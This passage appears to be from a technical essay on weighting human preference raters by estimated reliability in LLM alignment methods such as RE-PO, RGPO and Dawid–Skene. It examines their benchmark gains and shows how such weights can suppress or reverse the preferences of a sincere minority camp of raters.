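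With such a model, estimating reliability is easy. Suppose the model correctly gives one output in every pair a 90 percent chance of being the better one. A rater with reliability 0.8 then chooses that output $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74$ percent of the time. Starting from 0.5, successive updates to the reliability estimate give 0.69, 0.76 and 0.78, and approach 0.80. The proof works because the likelihood of a single rater's answers has only one peak when the model's probabilities are fixed.

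A model can rank every pair correctly and still produce a wrong estimate of a rater's reliability. If it assigns the higher-ranked option a probability of 99 percent instead of 90, the same answers give an estimate of 0.74, because the model treats ordinary close calls as rater errors. If it assigns 70 percent, the estimate rises to 1. In practice the model also learns from the raters it then evaluates, so a shared mistake can make careful raters who disagree look unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, and they start from models already trained to follow instructions.

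The RE-PO paper tested its reliability estimates by adding synthetic errors to UltraFeedback comparisons and training a half-billion-parameter model, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates closely followed the true reliability, both with one simulated rater and with two raters when only one became noisier. This shows that RE-PO can measure errors that researchers inject into otherwise consistent data.

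With real raters, the estimated reliabilities depend on the starting value. When Cao and colleagues fitted individual reliabilities to MultiPref's 227 raters, most estimates were close to 1, and they moved closer as the starting value rose from 0.80 to 0.99. A group of raters had much lower estimates at every starting value. One reason for the dependence is that when the model scores both responses equally, $w_i$ equals the current reliability, so the update leaves the reliability unchanged. DPO starts in this state for every pair.

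Ghafouri and colleagues propose basing the weights instead on how consistently each rater answers over time, under different wordings and in different orders. This requires neither a calibrated model nor agreement with other raters. They combine these measures into one score and multiply the rater's loss by it. The score could be an average or the lowest of the measures, so a rater with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get 0.7 with the average and 0.3 with the lowest. Both require repeated questions, which most preference datasets lack.

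### Benchmark gains from RE-PO

The main experiments trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four methods. IPO pulls the score gap towards a fixed target, SimPO scores outputs by their average log-probability per token, and CPO adds a reward for making the preferred output more probable. Cao and colleagues compared each method with its RE-PO version and with label smoothing, which assumes every label has the same fixed chance of being wrong.

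The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares each output with a reference output on 805 instructions. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long outputs, followed by the raw win rate.

| Model | Method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 28.5 / 28.6 | 29.7 / 27.5 | 35.5 / 33.0 |
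| | IPO | 30.8 / 28.0 | 29.7 / 28.7 | 32.9 / 30.5 |
| | SimPO | 28.3 / 29.7 | 26.5 / 27.1 | 30.4 / 32.9 |
| | CPO | 26.3 / 26.4 | 28.5 / 28.8 | 27.6 / 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 40.8 / 42.9 | 41.3 / 42.6 | 44.1 / 46.2 |
| | IPO | 43.6 / 41.6 | 40.3 / 38.2 | 48.3 / 48.6 |
| | SimPO | 44.5 / 37.1 | 48.1 / 38.7 | 46.9 / 39.4 |
| | CPO | 35.9 / 40.3 | 35.3 / 34.8 | 40.1 / 43.8 |

RE-PO beat the standard method in all eight rows, by an average of 3.4 points on the length-controlled rate. (The paper's text once gives 48.6 for standard IPO on Llama-3, but the table's 43.6 matches the reported 4.7-point gain.) Label smoothing, which needs no estimate of reliability, did better than RE-PO for CPO on Mistral on both measures, and for SimPO on Llama-3 on the length-controlled rate.

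RE-PO also changes IPO's loss, so the comparison with IPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. To turn a loss into a probability, RE-PO subtracts the loss for the recorded choice from the loss for the reversed one and applies the logistic function. IPO's loss is $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is the difference between the two outputs' log-probability ratios, so the probability is $\sigma(2h/\beta)$. Even if RE-PO treated every answer as fully reliable, it would minimise a logistic loss like DPO's instead of IPO's squared error. Cao and colleagues note that the converted objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind. Some of the IPO gain may therefore come from the new loss.

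The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, depends heavily on the starting reliability:

| Starting reliability | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.9 (used in the main experiments) | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.55 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |

With any of the other three values, the length-controlled gain over standard DPO would be between 2.4 and 2.9 points. The update speed mattered about as much. At $\alpha=0.01$, the length-controlled rate was 30.1 and the raw rate was 27.2, below standard DPO's raw rate of 28.6.

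Cao and colleagues suggest that a high starting value gives noisy labels too much weight and a low one slows learning. But the scores don't change smoothly with the starting value, since 0.55 did slightly better than 0.75 on the length-controlled win rate. A win rate near 30 percent on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain part of the pattern. A developer who picks the best starting value on the same benchmark used to measure the gain will also tend to overestimate the gain.

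### Do the gains come from knowing the raters?

The results in the main table can't come from distinguishing between raters, because RE-PO had to use one reliability for all raters in those datasets. Its weights varied only because the language model gave some recorded choices a higher probability than others.

The MultiPref experiment estimated a separate reliability for each of 227 people. Compared with standard DPO, the full method raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama-3. The raw win rates rose by 2.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. But Cao and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model trained on the same MultiPref answers using one shared reliability, which would isolate the effect of the rater-level weights. The length-controlled gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points are similar to the 7.0 and 3.3 points that RE-PO gained on the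 other datasets without rater identities, so they are weak evidence that the identities helped.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, test RGPO, a method that uses the raters' answers more directly. It runs Dawid–Skene before involving the language model. Each comparison has three possible latent labels, "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", so each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix. RGPO keeps the most probable label for each pair and drops the pairs it labels as ties.

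It then weights the remaining pairs by how far the raters agreed. A rater's score $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries of the confusion matrix. Among the raters who didn't answer "tie", let $P$ be the share of the total score that belongs to those who chose A. The weight in the DPO loss is

$$\tilde s=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(s)+1\big),\qquad s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

If raters with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 choose B and one with a score of 0.5 chooses A, the pair's weight is 0.63. It would be 0.59 if all four had the same score, so the reliability estimates have little effect at this stage. The weights also span a narrow range, from 0.50 for an evenly split pair to 0.88 for a unanimous one, so a contested pair never gets a weight near zero. A rater who guesses evenly among the three labels scores ⅓ and still counts for half as much as one who scores ⅔.

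Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, each with about four rater judgments, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The baseline used an unweighted vote. Each table cell shows the win rate without RGPO, then with it. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge on 500 difficult prompts.

| Data | Method | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
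|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.55 → 38.30 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.82 → 51.95 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| | SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.09 → 80.05 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| | IPO | 42.04 → 42.94 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.56 → 55.82 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.78 → 31.82 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.34 → 46.42 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| | SimPO | 28.62 → 40.32 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.01 → 38.46 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
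| | IPO | 38.72 → 38.78 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.56 → 48.19 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, including the raw win rates. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the improvements as statistically significant, 10 of them for SimPO. The biggest gains came where ordinary SimPO had failed on HelpSteer2. Even with RGPO, the Llama-3 model trained this way scored 26.1 on Arena-Hard, down from 36.9 before any preference training.

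Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, for DPO on Llama-3 and MultiPref:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an unweighted vote | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| Agreement weights only | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.6 |
| DPO without low-confidence answers | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.2 |

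The agreement weights did not help on their own, so most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene labels. But those labels also reduced the amount of training data. Dawid–Skene labelled 29 percent of the pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent for the vote, which left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO shortens training by about 19 percent, and the smaller dataset accounts for nearly all of that reduction.

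Dropping contested pairs might have produced much of the improvement without any estimate of rater reliability. The last row of the table is only a partial check, because it excludes answers that raters marked as guesses or as uncertain, and those were just 4 percent of the answers. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, starting with those where the vote was closest.

The HelpSteer2 data don't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all answers in the same position in the record as coming from one person, which gave six proxy raters. They found systematic differences between the positions and argue that these carry useful information. But if RGPO works about as well with six proxy raters as with 227 real ones, the gains may owe little to information about individual raters.

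The two methods also score the same MultiPref raters very differently. RE-PO gives most of them a reliability near 1, while RGPO's average is 0.65. RGPO counts a missed tie as an error, whereas RE-PO assumes that even careful raters will disagree on close pairs and doesn't lower their scores for it. A rater's estimated reliability therefore depends a good deal on the rater model a developer chooses. In RGPO, scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to raters who had answered very few comparisons.

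### Tests with simulated raters

Simulations can isolate the effect of rater-level estimates because researchers can keep the answers fixed and change only how the learner treats the raters. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robots. Their learner, TTP, uses a neural network to predict the reward of a movement. It also uses the Boltzmann model with one trust parameter per rater, which may be negative. Each rater judges different pairs, so the raters are linked only through the shared network.

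The sign ambiguity matters because a robot trained on reversed scores would learn the opposite behaviour. TTP therefore starts with equal trust for every rater and a reward of zero for every movement, so the first step is an equally weighted vote in which the majority decides the direction. TTP also rescales the trust values so that the largest has an absolute value of 1, and further reduces the influence of low-trust raters. For the same prediction error, a rater with trust 0.2 has 4 percent of the influence of one with trust 1.

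The table shows how often the learned reward pointed the right way in 200 simulated runs.

| Four raters | Large random starting rewards | Starting rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 18% | 100% |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

Across every possible mixture of ten raters, the zero start succeeded about 99 percent of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and did no better than chance when the two groups were tied. A rater who reversed only some answers got a trust value near zero or slightly above, because such answers contain little usable information in either direction.

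Hosseini and colleagues then trained robots with TTP and with PEBBLE, which uses the same learning procedure but treats all raters alike. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, three raters were reliable and one gave reversed answers. TTP reached about 85 percent success, while PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME, which tries to detect individual bad answers, reached about half of TTP's rate. When the fourth rater guessed at random instead, every method learned something and the differences between them were smaller.

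An adversary can be more useful than a guesser, because TTP can reverse the adversary's answers. In a walking task with 500 comparisons and five raters, TTP scored 533 with two reliable raters, two guessers and one adversary, but 263 when a third guesser replaced the adversary. The advantage disappeared by about 3,000 comparisons.

TTP also beat a version that used Crowd-BT's formula for the raters, with a return of about 950 against 850 on the same task. The simulated raters followed the Boltzmann model, so this was a favourable test for TTP.

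Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study a situation closer to a commercial chatbot. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but nobody else answers the same comparison, and the company can't add gold questions. Cai and Li suggest generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads them should choose the stronger model's response more often than one who clicks at random.

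If attentive users prefer the stronger model a fraction $\mu$ of the time, user $j$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12+a_j\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $a_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then infers each user's level from the number of times they chose the stronger model. It doesn't need to look at the prompts or responses.

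A user's attentiveness and $\mu$ can't both be estimated from the count alone. A fully attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ and a user with attentiveness 0.2 and $\mu=1$ both choose the stronger model 60 percent of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. Under that assumption, someone who mostly asks easy questions, on which both models do well, would look inattentive.

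Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 answers each because they had no answers from real users. When a user was attentive, a reward model chose the better response; otherwise, a coin flip decided. They dropped the 20 percent of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the remaining users' answers. In the table, "True attentiveness" means that they filtered by the simulated users' actual attentiveness rather than the estimates.

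| Models that wrote the responses | $\mu$ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, estimated attentiveness | Win rate, true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The win rates compare each model with Qwen2.5-7B before this training. When both responses came from the same model, the estimates gave no benefit, as the formula predicts. Using the users' true attentiveness instead still raised the win rate by eight points, so knowing which users were attentive helped even where the method couldn't identify them.

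These experiments filter users instead of weighting them. Cai and Li found that dropping a few users worked best when most were attentive, and that stricter filtering helped when more were careless. Weighting users would avoid the need for a single cutoff.

### What do the scores measure?

A higher score means something different in each of these experiments. RE-PO and RGPO rely mainly on automatic judges, so their gains show that a language model preferred the new outputs more often. Length-controlled scores correct for one known bias, toward longer outputs. Cao and colleagues also repeated the MultiPref evaluation with a judge from DeepSeek and found length-controlled gains of 2.7 and 4.1 points, close to the original 3.0 and 4.4. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single judge, but language models may share preferences that the raters don't have.

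RE-PO might be especially prone to this problem. It gives less weight to human choices to which a language model assigns low probability, and another language model then grades the result. If both models favor, say, a certain format, discounting the people who dislike it could raise the score.

Cai and Li's evaluation has a similar weakness. They used a reward model to simulate the attentive users' answers, and their main measure of quality is also a reward-model score, so the test shows whether filtering recovers the simulated standard. Hosseini and colleagues have the clearest measure, because a simulator can check whether the robot completed its task. A chatbot's answers to everyday questions can seldom be checked this way.

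None of these results measures whether the people who supplied the comparisons are happier with the trained model. A developer could ask them, or test how well the model predicts comparisons held out of training, but would still have to decide whose answers to count. Suppose weighting raises satisfaction from 70 to 74 percent among the four-fifths of raters with high estimated reliability, and lowers it from 60 to 40 percent among the rest. Satisfaction then rises by four points if the test counts only the first group, but falls from 68 to 67.2 percent if it counts everyone. If the second group had been clicking carelessly, the fall would mean little, but the training data alone may not show whether they were.

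The experiments also don't show how well the methods would work at a large AI company. The largest language model tested has 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues say RGPO still needs testing on larger ones. None of the four works describes a large developer that weights raters by estimated reliability. InstructGPT's loss has no weight for individual raters. Cai and Li describe ChatGPT's comparison feature, but not how OpenAI weighs the answers collected through it.

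## What do the estimates do when raters sincerely disagree?

Dawid–Skene treats any answer that differs from the latent label as an error, even when the rater sincerely prefers the other output and would choose it again if asked later.

### How a minority loses its weight

Suppose ten raters judge the same pairs of outputs. Six belong to camp A and four to camp B, and the raters in each camp share a preference. Each rater reports their camp's preference 90 percent of the time and the opposite by mistake the other 10 percent. The camps prefer the same output on 70 percent of pairs, and the other 30 percent are contested.

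If the estimator converges to A's preferences as the truth, A's raters appear 90 percent accurate. A rater from B matches A's preference 90 percent of the time on the agreed pairs, but only 10 percent of the time on the contested ones, where the rater matches it only by mistake. The B rater's estimated accuracy is therefore $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$.

All ten raters are equally careful, but each rater in camp A gets a log-odds weight of 2.20 and each rater in camp B gets 0.66, so camp B has 40 percent of the raters but about 17 percent of the total weight.

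The weights matter most on contested pairs. In a simple majority vote, B's choice wins about 21 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win, because some of A's raters make mistakes. Weighting the votes reduces this to 1.5 percent. For a reward model trained on the individual answers, weighting raises the share of answers favouring A's choice on these pairs from 58 to 77 percent, and the best-fitting score gap from 0.32 to 1.19.

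B's raters also get the low weight on pairs where the camps agree, although they are as accurate there as A's raters. If one rater from A and two from B judge such a pair, A's rater outweighs B's two combined, so the verdict is right 90 percent of the time, whereas an unweighted vote would be right 97 percent of the time.

If the camps agree on a share $a$ of pairs, B's estimated accuracy is $0.9a+0.1(1-a)=0.1+0.8a$.

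| Pairs on which the camps agree | Estimated accuracy of B's raters | Weight of each | B's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 32% |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.34 | −0.66 | reversed |

When the two camps agree on 50 percent of pairs, the estimator gives B's raters zero weight, as if they were guessing. Below 50 percent, their weight is negative, so their votes count against the outputs they choose. This adds support for A's choice on pairs where the camps disagree, and reduces support for the output both camps prefer on pairs where they agree. Two camps are unlikely to disagree on most pairs in an ordinary dataset, but they might if a developer collects several answers only on controversial prompts.

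The score-based models can reverse a minority's preferences in the same way. A group that mostly disagrees with the fitted scores gets a negative $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model, or an $\eta$ below one half in Crowd-BT and RE-PO. TTP would reverse the preferences of a group with the opposite taste, as it did with the simulated adversaries.

MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene that is popular in language research, assumes that a rater either gives the correct label, with a probability called competence, or answers from a personal habit that doesn't depend on the item. Because competence can't fall below zero, MACE can give a camp's labels no weight but can't count them as evidence for the opposite label. In the example with 70 percent agreement, competence would be 0.8 for A's raters and 0.32 for B's if their habits favoured neither label.

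If the labels have a fixed meaning, such as "safe" and "unsafe", a full confusion matrix can reduce the weight of a camp's votes more for one label than for the other. Suppose B's raters consider unsafe everything that A's raters do, plus a quarter of what A's raters consider safe. With the same slips as before, an "unsafe" vote from B gets a weight of 1.10 and a "safe" vote gets 1.95, compared with 2.20 for either vote from A.

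### Which camp does EM choose?

The example has so far assumed that the estimator converges to A's preferences. With unlimited pairs, each judged by all ten raters, EM does so quickly. Starting from the majority vote, the estimated accuracies are 0.87 for A's raters and 0.72 for B's after one round, and 0.90 and 0.67 after two, where they stay. The first estimates give A's raters more weight, which moves the labels of contested pairs towards A's preferences and lowers the estimated accuracy of B's raters further. Even if EM starts with B's preferences as the truth, A's raters have the higher estimated accuracy after about six rounds.

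With five raters in each camp, neither side has this advantage. Swapping the camps' roles leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a solution that treats A's preferences as the truth fits as well as one that treats B's as the truth. When the camps agree on 70 percent of pairs, a small early lead for one camp grows with each iteration until the estimates settle on its preferences. That lead could come from the starting values or from a few chance errors in the data. Two analysts with equally good samples from the same raters could therefore train models that favor opposite camps. If the camps disagree on only a few percent of pairs, EM can also settle between them and assign every rater the same accuracy.

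On contested pairs, B's raters usually match each other even when they don't match the latent label. This also violates conditional independence, so the estimates can differ from the simple calculation.

One effect is false confidence. If the ten raters split exactly by camp on a contested pair, the weighted vote gives camp A's choice a probability above 0.9999, even though four of them prefer the other output. A developer who used these probabilities to find doubtful labels would miss the contested pairs.

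EM may also favour a consistent camp over a larger one. Suppose A's six raters report their camp's preference only 70 percent of the time, perhaps because they care less about the difference, while B's four still report theirs 90 percent of the time. A majority vote then favours B's choice on 61 percent of the contested pairs, and EM moves further in that direction. Once EM converges on B's preferences, it rates A's raters as about 58 percent accurate and gives them only about 18 percent of the total weight.

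### Equal votes are not neutral either

Dropping the weights doesn't make the training neutral between the camps. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary reward learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes that the developer compares every pair equally often and that each output can have its own score.

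At the best fit, an output's predicted win rates against all the alternatives add up to the same total as its observed win rates. The predicted total rises with the output's score, so the output with the higher observed total must have the higher score. A small penalty on large scores doesn't affect the argument.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem. Output X is a blunt critique, Y a gentle critique and Z pure praise. Camp A, with 60 percent of the raters, prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Camp B prefers Y to Z and Z to X. The table uses the weights from the example with 70 percent agreement and leaves out slips, which wouldn't change the order.

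| Output | Average win rate, equal votes | Average win rate, reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| X (blunt) | 60% | 83% |
| Y (gentle) | 70% | 58% |
| Z (praise) | 20% | 8% |

With equal votes, the gentle critique wins because it beats Z by a wide margin, even though 60 percent of raters prefer the blunt critique, X, to it. Without Z, X would have won by 60 to 40, so the result depends on which other outputs the developer includes. Reliability weights also give a Borda count, but with weighted votes. In this example, they change the winner from an output that both camps find acceptable to the larger camp's favourite.

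The Borda count also ignores how much the outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one unit of value and 20 percent gain ten when the chatbot mentions the grant. Mentioning it would add 1.2 units per user on average, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. If the two groups otherwise behaved like the camps above, reliability weights would reduce the low-income users' share of the vote from 20 to 7 percent.

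Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows only which output a person prefers. The two rankings agree if the differences between people behave like random noise with the same distribution for every output. The researchers caution against giving people with extreme preferences too much influence, so the average isn't always the better goal.

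In HH-RLHF, raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One study tested the effect of mixing these two standards, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52.4 percent of these prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so on 3.7 percent. A model trained on both did so on 25.1 percent, a compromise that neither group of comparisons supports.

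The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, which a later section takes up.

### Evidence from subjective labels

Most evidence about which raters' views are lost when labels are combined comes from ratings of single texts, such as whether a post is hateful, rather than from comparisons of chatbot answers. The early studies mainly examined majority votes. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well raters in different groups agreed with the combined labels of a sentiment dataset. Average agreement was 0.42 for political moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, but neither these differences nor the difference between men and women was statistically significant. However, according to Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, that study showed that the combined labels were closer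 to white raters' opinions than to Black raters', because Black raters were underrepresented.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a classifier to predict each rater's label separately. They used 27,665 social-media posts, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 raters. Combining the predictions gave an $F_1$ score of 59.5 for the majority's label, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained directly on that label. One possible reason is that different raters judged different posts, so a phrase could count as hateful in one post and harmless in another only because the raters had changed. On six emotion-labelling tasks the results were mixed, partly because many raters had given few answers.

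Fleisig, Abebe and Klein were interested in cases where the people a remark targets are a small part of the rater pool. Their model used raters' demographics and survey answers to predict how offensive each rater would find a text on a five-point scale. Using this information reduced the average prediction error from 0.88 to 0.69 points, which means that much of the disagreement came from who the raters were rather than random error.

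Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested Dawid–Skene itself on two simulated camps. They split 150 raters 80 to 20 between the camps and collected five answers on each of 500 items, or about 17 answers per rater. They varied the share of items on which the camps disagreed from none to all, and the share of random answers from 0 to 25 percent. Dawid–Skene, MACE, majority vote and two related models all recovered the majority's labels well, but they got the minority's labels wrong more often as the camps disagreed on more items. The two-camp arithmetic predicts this result, because an estimator that always returns the majority's label is right for the minority only where the camps agree.

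Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, infers a separate label for each group and estimates each rater's competence against their own group's label. The analyst has to specify which group each rater belongs to. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The correlations were about the same for majority and minority raters, but MACE could still have underrated minority raters, because lowering all their scores by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation within that group.

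The benefit was less clear with human ratings from the POPQUORN dataset. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new raters' politeness ratings better than models trained on MACE's labels or on the raw answers, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) mentions that POPQUORN's creators had already removed raters with particularly low MACE competence. Some of those raters may have been sincere dissenters, so POPQUORN may also understate the problem.

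Checking this requires data that still contain the removed raters. For *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable. In DICES-350, 123 people, 19 of whom the organisers had identified as spammers, rated the safety of 350 items. In a survey of crowdworkers about their jobs, 207 people answered 16 questions, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked raters by MACE competence, by average agreement with other raters, and by CrowdTruth, an agreement score that allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters a few at a time.

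On DICES-350, MACE and average agreement identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of raters, or about two to five people. On the crowdworker survey, no method classified the raters more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises accuracy as much as removing a genuine rater lowers it, so at least half of the raters removed at every cutoff were genuine. As the methods removed more people, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters.

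The spammers were hard to find because most of them answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out usually gave nearly the same answer to every question. Someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with others more often than a thoughtful person with unusual opinions will. In simulations, all the methods identified raters who answered at random, but average agreement and CrowdTruth failed to identify raters who always gave the most common answer. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but not in the crowdworker survey.

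The study used only two datasets, and the organisers may have misclassified some of the spammers. It also removed raters completely, whereas a reliability weight would usually leave dissenters some influence. It didn't test Dawid–Skene, although MACE makes similar assumptions.

How much a minority loses depends on how far the groups differ, and often they hardly differ. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared groups in three datasets. In two of them, one of seven comparisons by gender, age, ethnicity or nationality was significant, but only barely ($p=0.048$), which could easily be chance. In the third, HS-Brexit, one group of raters gave the positive label 5 percent of the time and the other 21 percent. If both groups judged the same texts and an estimator took the first group's labels as the truth, it would count at least three-quarters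 of the second group's positive labels as errors.

Demographics also predict a rater's camp imperfectly, since people of the same age and gender may have opposite tastes. The next section covers how to find camps that aren't known in advance.

RE-PO has a related problem, because it relies on the language model's predictions to find errors. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on combined labels in three toxicity datasets. The classifiers were less confident on texts that raters disagreed about, with correlations between confidence and agreement of 0.37 to 0.45. Low confidence is often a sign of a wrong label, but here it was also a sign of disagreement. On texts where the classifiers' confidence was below one half, a model trained with information about which rater gave each label was more confident in the minority's answers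 than in the majority's. A method that discounts improbable answers could therefore discount a minority even if it never estimated anyone's reliability.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on subjective annotation, criticises filtering after collection as "diversity-washing". It cites automatic filters that disproportionately excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women. Those filters select training data rather than raters, so they are only an analogy for reliability weights.

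*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that, on subjective tasks, an analyst could score raters higher on quality if they belong to minority groups or are more sensitive to offensive content. Dawid–Skene does the opposite when these raters disagree with the majority. An analyst who raises their weights is deciding whose views should count, and has to defend that decision.

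### When one camp is wrong about a fact

The calculation in the two-camp example is the same whether the camps differ in taste or in knowledge. Suppose the raters are comparing medical answers, and B's four raters believe that antibiotics cure colds. A's choice is then the correct one on the contested pairs. The estimated accuracy of 0.66 is B's true accuracy, and a developer would want B's raters to have low weight. The weighted vote gives the correct answer on 98.5 percent of contested pairs, compared with 79 percent for an unweighted vote. If B's raters were wrong on most pairs, it would also be right to reverse their votes.

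Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale, from counting how often a name appears in a document to judging whether a text is sexist. In tasks like counting, disagreement means that someone has made a mistake, and the analyst should resolve it. Tasks like judging sexism require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so the analyst should preserve the disagreement. Some of it will still come from inattention or unclear instructions, so not every answer should get full weight.

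Raters can largely agree and still be wrong. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to make their raters agree and succeeded, but with categories that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A viewer who disagreed with that rating would have looked unreliable.

The minority can also be the side that knows the facts. If B's raters are four pharmacists and A's are six laypeople who share a misconception, the weights reduce the share of correct verdicts on contested pairs from 21 percent to 1.5 percent. The pharmacists do better if the laypeople are less consistent, as in the earlier example, where A's raters reported their camp's preference only 70 percent of the time and EM's verdicts matched B's preference. Experts who agree on the correct answer can therefore outweigh a larger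 group whose answers vary, but not one that consistently gives the same wrong answer. Gold questions could show which camp to trust on disputed facts, but on questions of taste the organiser's answer would only be one more preference.

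## Can the data tell error from sincere disagreement?

In the two-camp example, camp B's careful raters got an estimated accuracy of 0.66 because their preferences often differed from the majority's. A careless rater who errs 34 percent of the time would get the same estimate. An analyst can often tell the two cases apart by also checking how much the dissenters agree with one another, or by asking them some questions twice.

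### Agreement among the dissenters

As before, camp A has six raters, the camps prefer the same output on 70 percent of pairs, and each rater makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. The table compares the four raters in camp B with four careless raters who have no preferences of their own and err independently.

| How often the rater... | Careless rater | Rater from camp B |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with a rater from camp A | 63% | 63% |
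| agrees with another rater of the same kind | 55% | 82% |
| gives the same answer when asked again | 55% | 82% |

Agreement with the majority is identical, but camp B's raters agree with one another far more often than careless raters do.

The covariance matrix from the spectral method shows the same difference. A careless rater with accuracy 0.66 has an edge over chance of 0.32, so two such raters have a covariance of about 0.10. Two raters from camp B have a covariance of 0.64, which a single accuracy per rater can't explain. If we fill the diagonal with the covariance of two raters of the same kind, the matrix with careless raters has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4.2, while the matrix with two camps has two, 4.6 and 1.8. In the eigenvector for 1.8, camp A's raters have one sign and camp B's have the other, so the analyst can tell which raters belong to the same camp.

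The leading eigenvector alone would be misleading. Camp B's entries in it are positive and 75 percent as large as camp A's, so camp B's raters look like somewhat less reliable members of the same group.

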